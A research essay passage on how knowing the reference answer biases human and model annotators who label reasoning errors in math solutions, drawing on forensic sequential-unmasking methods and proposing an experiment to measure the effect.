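| Condition | Balanced accuracy | Sound solutions passed | Flawed right-answer solutions flagged | First error named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer hidden | 0.637 | 66% | 52% | 26% |
| Answer shown from the start | 0.796 | 76% | 44% | 38% |
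| Answer shown after a first verdict | 0.783 | 71% | 49% | 42% |
| One step at a time, answer hidden | 0.614 | 65% | Not reported | 20% |

Models given the answer late identified the first error correctly more often than models given it from the start, but accepted fewer sound solutions. The researchers don't report how well the control group located errors, so some of the improvement may come from looking at the solution twice.

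With human annotators, the interface would hide the answer until they saved their labels. They would then have to look at each solution a second time, which should be brief when the answer confirms their verdict. They might be reluctant to change labels they had already saved, which would preserve mistakes as well as correct objections. They might also read less carefully the first time if they knew they would see the answer later.

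The project should keep both labels, because the first better records what a reader found in the steps and the second is probably more accurate about the whole solution.

### Rules for changing a label

Forensic scientists face a similar problem when they compare a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's print. An examiner who has seen the suspect's print may find matching details in the smudge because they expect to. An annotator who knows the answer may likewise read "per foot" into a step that doesn't contain it.

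Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, propose a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. Examiners analyse the crime-scene evidence first, record what they found and how confident they are, and only then see the suspect's sample. An earlier version of the procedure let them revise their analysis freely afterwards if they documented the changes. Dror and colleagues object that documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. They suggest several possible limits:

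- Examiners can make only a certain number of changes.
- They can add to the first analysis but can't delete anything from it.
- If they were confident at first, a change needs a blind review by another examiner, or is forbidden.

To support tracking such changes, they cite Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014). *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* includes a false identification in which the examiner had substantially revised the first analysis after seeing the comparison print.

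For step labels, a ban on deletions would let annotators mark new errors after seeing the answer but not withdraw errors they had already marked. The judge in the example above would keep its two correct objections, but also its 19 false alarms. This rule might suit projects where the goal is to find hidden flaws and every objection can be rechecked, but it would be a poor one for labels used for training without further checks.

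The rule based on confidence seems better. A correct final answer gives no reason to change their mind to an annotator who was certain that 80 × 0.2 isn't 1.6, though it might give a good reason to one who doubted an unfamiliar inequality. Confidence ratings add one click per solution, and only changes to confident labels would need another reader.

*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extends the method to expert decisions more generally. Experts start with the evidence, then receive other relevant information in an order that depends on how biasing, objective and relevant it is (*Evaluating the validity of testimony*). For step labels, a sensible order would be the problem and the steps, then the solution's conclusion, then the reference answer. Annotators would see the reference solution last, and only if they still couldn't judge a step.

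The evidence that forensic examiners need some protection from bias is stronger than the evidence that this procedure works. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that counted 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, in which examiners showed confirmation bias. Dror and colleagues argue for their procedure but don't test it. The FBI's fingerprint laboratory moved towards a more linear approach after it wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, in the investigation of the 2004 Madrid train bombings. According to *Biased and Biasing*, this was partly a response to an official finding that circular reasoning had contributed to the error. The change shows that the laboratory took the risk seriously, but it isn't evidence that the new approach reduced mistakes.

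Some forensic scientists object that examiners make more accurate decisions when they know more about a case. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by Thompson, who modelled what happens when irrelevant information, such as photographs of a victim, leads an examiner to declare a match on weaker evidence, and found that the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly. This reply applies less strongly to annotation, because a wrong final answer proves that a solution contains an error. It supports delaying the answer more than withholding it permanently.

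The expanded method should also be easier to apply in annotation than in forensic work. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of research on crime scene examination, finds it unclear how investigators could follow the method at a scene. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) published a worksheet, *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, to help laboratories apply the method to casework. Annotation software can enforce the order and record every change.

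### One step at a time

Showing annotators one step at a time hides how the attempt ended, which should limit hindsight bias. This suits OpenAI's question, which asks whether a smart person might reasonably have tried the step, because the annotator is in nearly the same position as the solver.

Yeadon and colleagues tried this with their models, without giving them the reference answer. For each step, the model was given the problem and the solution up to that point, and judged only whether the latest step introduced an error. The researchers counted a solution as flagged if the model marked any step as an error, and took the earliest marked step as the first error. As the table shows, the models did slightly worse overall than when they were given the complete solution, and identified the first error less often. They also missed more flawed solutions (42% against 38%).

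Judging every step separately gives a judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If a judge wrongly rejects 3% of valid steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject 26% of sound ten-step solutions. In the experiment, models judging step by step passed between 18% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) and 97% (Claude Fable 5) of sound solutions. DeepSeek had passed even fewer when it read solutions whole, so the step-by-step method doesn't explain its false alarms. On average, the models passed about as many sound solutions with either method.

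The researchers caution that they can't attribute the worse results to hiding the ending, because the method also divides up the solution and requires annotators to make many decisions instead of one.

In *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024) also compared asking a model for the first error directly with asking it about each step in turn. They used grade-school problems and older models, and measured how often the model chose the step containing the first error.

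| Model | Without a reference solution: asked directly | Without a reference solution: step by step | With a reference solution: asked directly | With a reference solution: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

Going step by step helped the weakest model but made the other two worse when they had a reference solution. The two studies give little reason to expect more accurate labels from this method, but they didn't test people, whose hindsight bias is the main reason to try it.

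The method would also slow down human readers and make some steps hard for them to judge. A line such as "let n be even" may be an unjustified assumption or the first half of a proof by cases, and the annotator can't tell until the next lines appear. A project could let annotators change earlier labels as they read on, then lock them before the last step appears. This would remove some needless objections while still hiding the result.

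### Separate questions and written reasons

Annotators who know that an answer is wrong may look for a step to blame partly because they have no other way to record the failure. Asking about the answer and the reasoning separately lets them record a wrong answer without blaming a step. In the cyclist problem, an annotator could mark 25 km/h as wrong and then look for a false statement, without having to treat the invented distance as the cause.

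Yeadon and colleagues used this format and gave annotators an example of how to apply it. In the example, the problem states that an object falls from height R, but step 2 of the solution uses 2R. Step 7 contains a separate mistake that determines the final answer, but the correct first-error label is still step 2.

Asking annotators more questions doesn't always help. The pilot also asked how coherent each solution was and what type of error it contained, but the researchers dropped both questions because the answers added so little. Annotators gave the same coherence rating in 92% of judgements and used just two of the error types in about 75%.

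Asking separate questions about the final answer and the reasoning adds very little work, particularly if software checks the final answer. It would be better to ask about the reasoning first, so that annotators don't judge the steps just after marking the answer wrong. Yeadon and colleagues didn't compare separate questions with a single combined one, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Annotators can also explain an error in their own words before they see anyone else's account of it. Daheim and colleagues used this order when four teachers assessed language models' descriptions of students' mistakes. Each teacher read the problem and the conversation, then explained the error in an open text box before seeing the models' descriptions, because the researchers didn't want these to bias the teacher's understanding. The study had no comparison group, and teachers who assessed the same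 descriptions agreed only modestly on whether they were correct (a kappa of 0.30).

When the same project collected first-error labels, teachers could open the reference solution from the start to make the task easier. They agreed fairly well (kappa of 0.75). The two figures come from different tasks, so they don't show that seeing the reference improved agreement.

An annotator's written reason for rejecting a step should identify the false statement and what is wrong with it. "Step 5 divides 120 by 5 and gets 25" is specific enough, but "step 1 makes up a distance" doesn't explain why the made-up distance matters. This requirement should discourage annotators from rejecting steps on suspicion alone. It won't help them notice flaws in solutions with right answers, because they write a reason only after they see something wrong.

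### Two groups of annotators

A project can also show the answer to only some of its annotators. This normally doubles the cost, but ProcessBench and LSR-Ben already collected at least three labels for each solution. A similar project could withhold the answer from one or two of the three annotators without needing more labels, though those annotators would read more slowly.

Disagreements between annotators who see the reference answer and those who don't would show where the answer affected the labels. If those who don't see it object much more often to a solution whose final answer is correct, either they are raising false alarms or the others are missing flaws. Someone then has to review the disputed steps, and that person should not see the reference answer or know which group objected. Otherwise, the answer could still influence the final label.

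Applying this to only a random tenth of the solutions would be cheaper. It wouldn't correct the other labels, but users of the dataset could estimate how much the answer had affected those labels.

### Planting flaws in right-answer solutions

OpenAI regularly mixed test problems into PRM800K's annotation work to catch careless annotators. A project could do the same with right-answer solutions that contain a known flaw. In the cyclist problem, for example, someone could swap the two travel times:

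1. The distance is not given, so suppose the town is 60 km away.
2. The ride out takes 60 ÷ 20 = 2 hours.
3. The ride back takes 60 ÷ 30 = 3 hours.
4. The whole trip is 120 km and takes 5 hours.
5. 120 ÷ 5 = 24, so the average speed is 24 km/h.

Steps 2 and 3 are both false, but their errors cancel, so the answer is right. An annotator who passes this solution hasn't checked the divisions.

Planting flaws in solutions that reach the right answer directly measures what share of flaws annotators catch where knowing the answer is most likely to hurt. It also gives annotators a reason to keep reading after they see the right answer, especially if they receive feedback on what they missed. Someone has to write each flaw and confirm that the rest of the solution is sound, which takes much longer for an Olympiad proof than for arithmetic.

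Twenty planted flaws are too few to measure one annotator's recall precisely. An annotator who catches 12 of them could plausibly have a true recall anywhere from 36% to 81%. If 200 planted flaws are spread over all the annotators and they catch the same share, the group's average recall is plausibly between about 53% and 67%, provided that individuals don't differ much. Planted flaws are therefore better for measuring a project's overall recall than for deciding whom to dismiss.

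Planted flaws may also be unrealistic, which is why Yeadon and colleagues avoided them. An annotator might catch swapped travel times and still miss a subtle unjustified assumption. Some of the tests should therefore be real flawed solutions that experts have already examined closely.

### An experiment with human annotators

Researchers could measure how the reference answer affects annotators by randomly splitting them into two groups, showing the answer to only one, and keeping the solutions and the rest of the task the same. They would report results separately for flawed solutions with right answers, sound solutions with right answers, and flawed solutions with wrong answers, because opposite effects could cancel out in a single accuracy figure.

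The flawed right-answer solutions determine how large the experiment must be, because they are the rarest. Suppose answer-blind annotators catch 60% of these flaws, and researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 50% when the answer is shown. With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.50, the usual approximation for comparing two proportions is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives about 385 flawed right-answer solutions per group. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% two-sided test, meaning a 5% risk of reporting a difference in either direction when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The formula assumes the judgements are independent.

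About one in ten of the physics solutions were of this kind. At that rate, the researchers would need about 3,850 solutions to find 385. The table shows how quickly the number needed grows when the effect is smaller.

| Fall in recall | Flawed right-answer solutions per group | Solutions needed if one in ten is of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.40 | 95 | 950 |
| 0.60 to 0.50 | 385 | 3,850 |
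| 0.52 to 0.44 (the models' averages) | 609 | 6,090 |
| 0.60 to 0.55 | 1,531 | 15,310 |

Both groups can read the same 3,850 solutions, for a total of 7,700 readings. At five minutes each, the readings would take about 640 hours and cost about $13,000 at $20 an hour, the minimum Daheim and colleagues paid their teachers. Experts on harder problems would cost several times more because they charge more and read more slowly.

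Judgements by the same person aren't independent, since some annotators are stricter than others. Suppose each group has ten annotators, who each judge about 39 of the flawed solutions, and differences between annotators account for 5% of the variation in verdicts. The number of judgements needed then nearly triples, to about 1,100 per group. The researchers could avoid most of this increase by showing each annotator the answer for a random half of their solutions, because each annotator, strict or lenient, would then contribute equally to both conditions.

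The researchers could also test the delayed answer with little extra work. Annotators in the answer-blind condition would save their labels, see the answer, and decide whether to change anything. Their first labels would be used in the main comparison, and their changes would measure the effect of the delayed answer. To encourage a careful first reading, the researchers could reveal the answers only at the end of a session.

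Collecting only solutions likely to reach the right answer through flawed reasoning would reduce the number of readings. Shukla and colleagues expect about one solution in ten to be of this kind. If their sample contains too few, they plan to add right-answer solutions whose steps an automatic scorer rates poorly. However, the scorer finds only certain kinds of flaw, and annotators may notice how often right answers come with errors and read more suspiciously than usual.

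### Who decides which solutions are flawed?

To measure recall, the researchers need to know which solutions contain an error, and they must judge this independently of the answer. If experts who know the answer supply the labels, they may miss the same flaws as the annotators who know it, and the experiment would underestimate the effect of showing the answer.

Planted flaws avoid the problem because whoever inserts them knows where they are. Artificial problems in which software can check every step, like those of Puduppully and colleagues, also avoid it. Neither fully represents the solutions annotators usually see, so the experiment also needs natural errors and people to identify them.

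A separate panel of experts could judge whether the steps are correct. After the experiment, the researchers would collect every step that anyone in either group had marked as wrong and add a random sample of steps that nobody had marked. The panel would see the problem and the solution through the step in question, but not the rest of the solution, the reference answer or who, if anyone, had marked the step as wrong. At least two experts would judge each step and state exactly what was false in any they rejected. Experts will sometimes work out the answer themselves, but they still won't know whether the solution reached it.

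The panel would need objections from both groups, because searching only for flaws that answer-blind readers notice would favour the answer-blind group. The sample of unmarked steps would give a rough estimate of how many errors both groups missed.

Researchers could start with the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have right answers but flawed steps, which is more than the 385 in the calculation. But the experts who found those flaws knew the answers, so an experiment using only these solutions would probably underestimate the effect.
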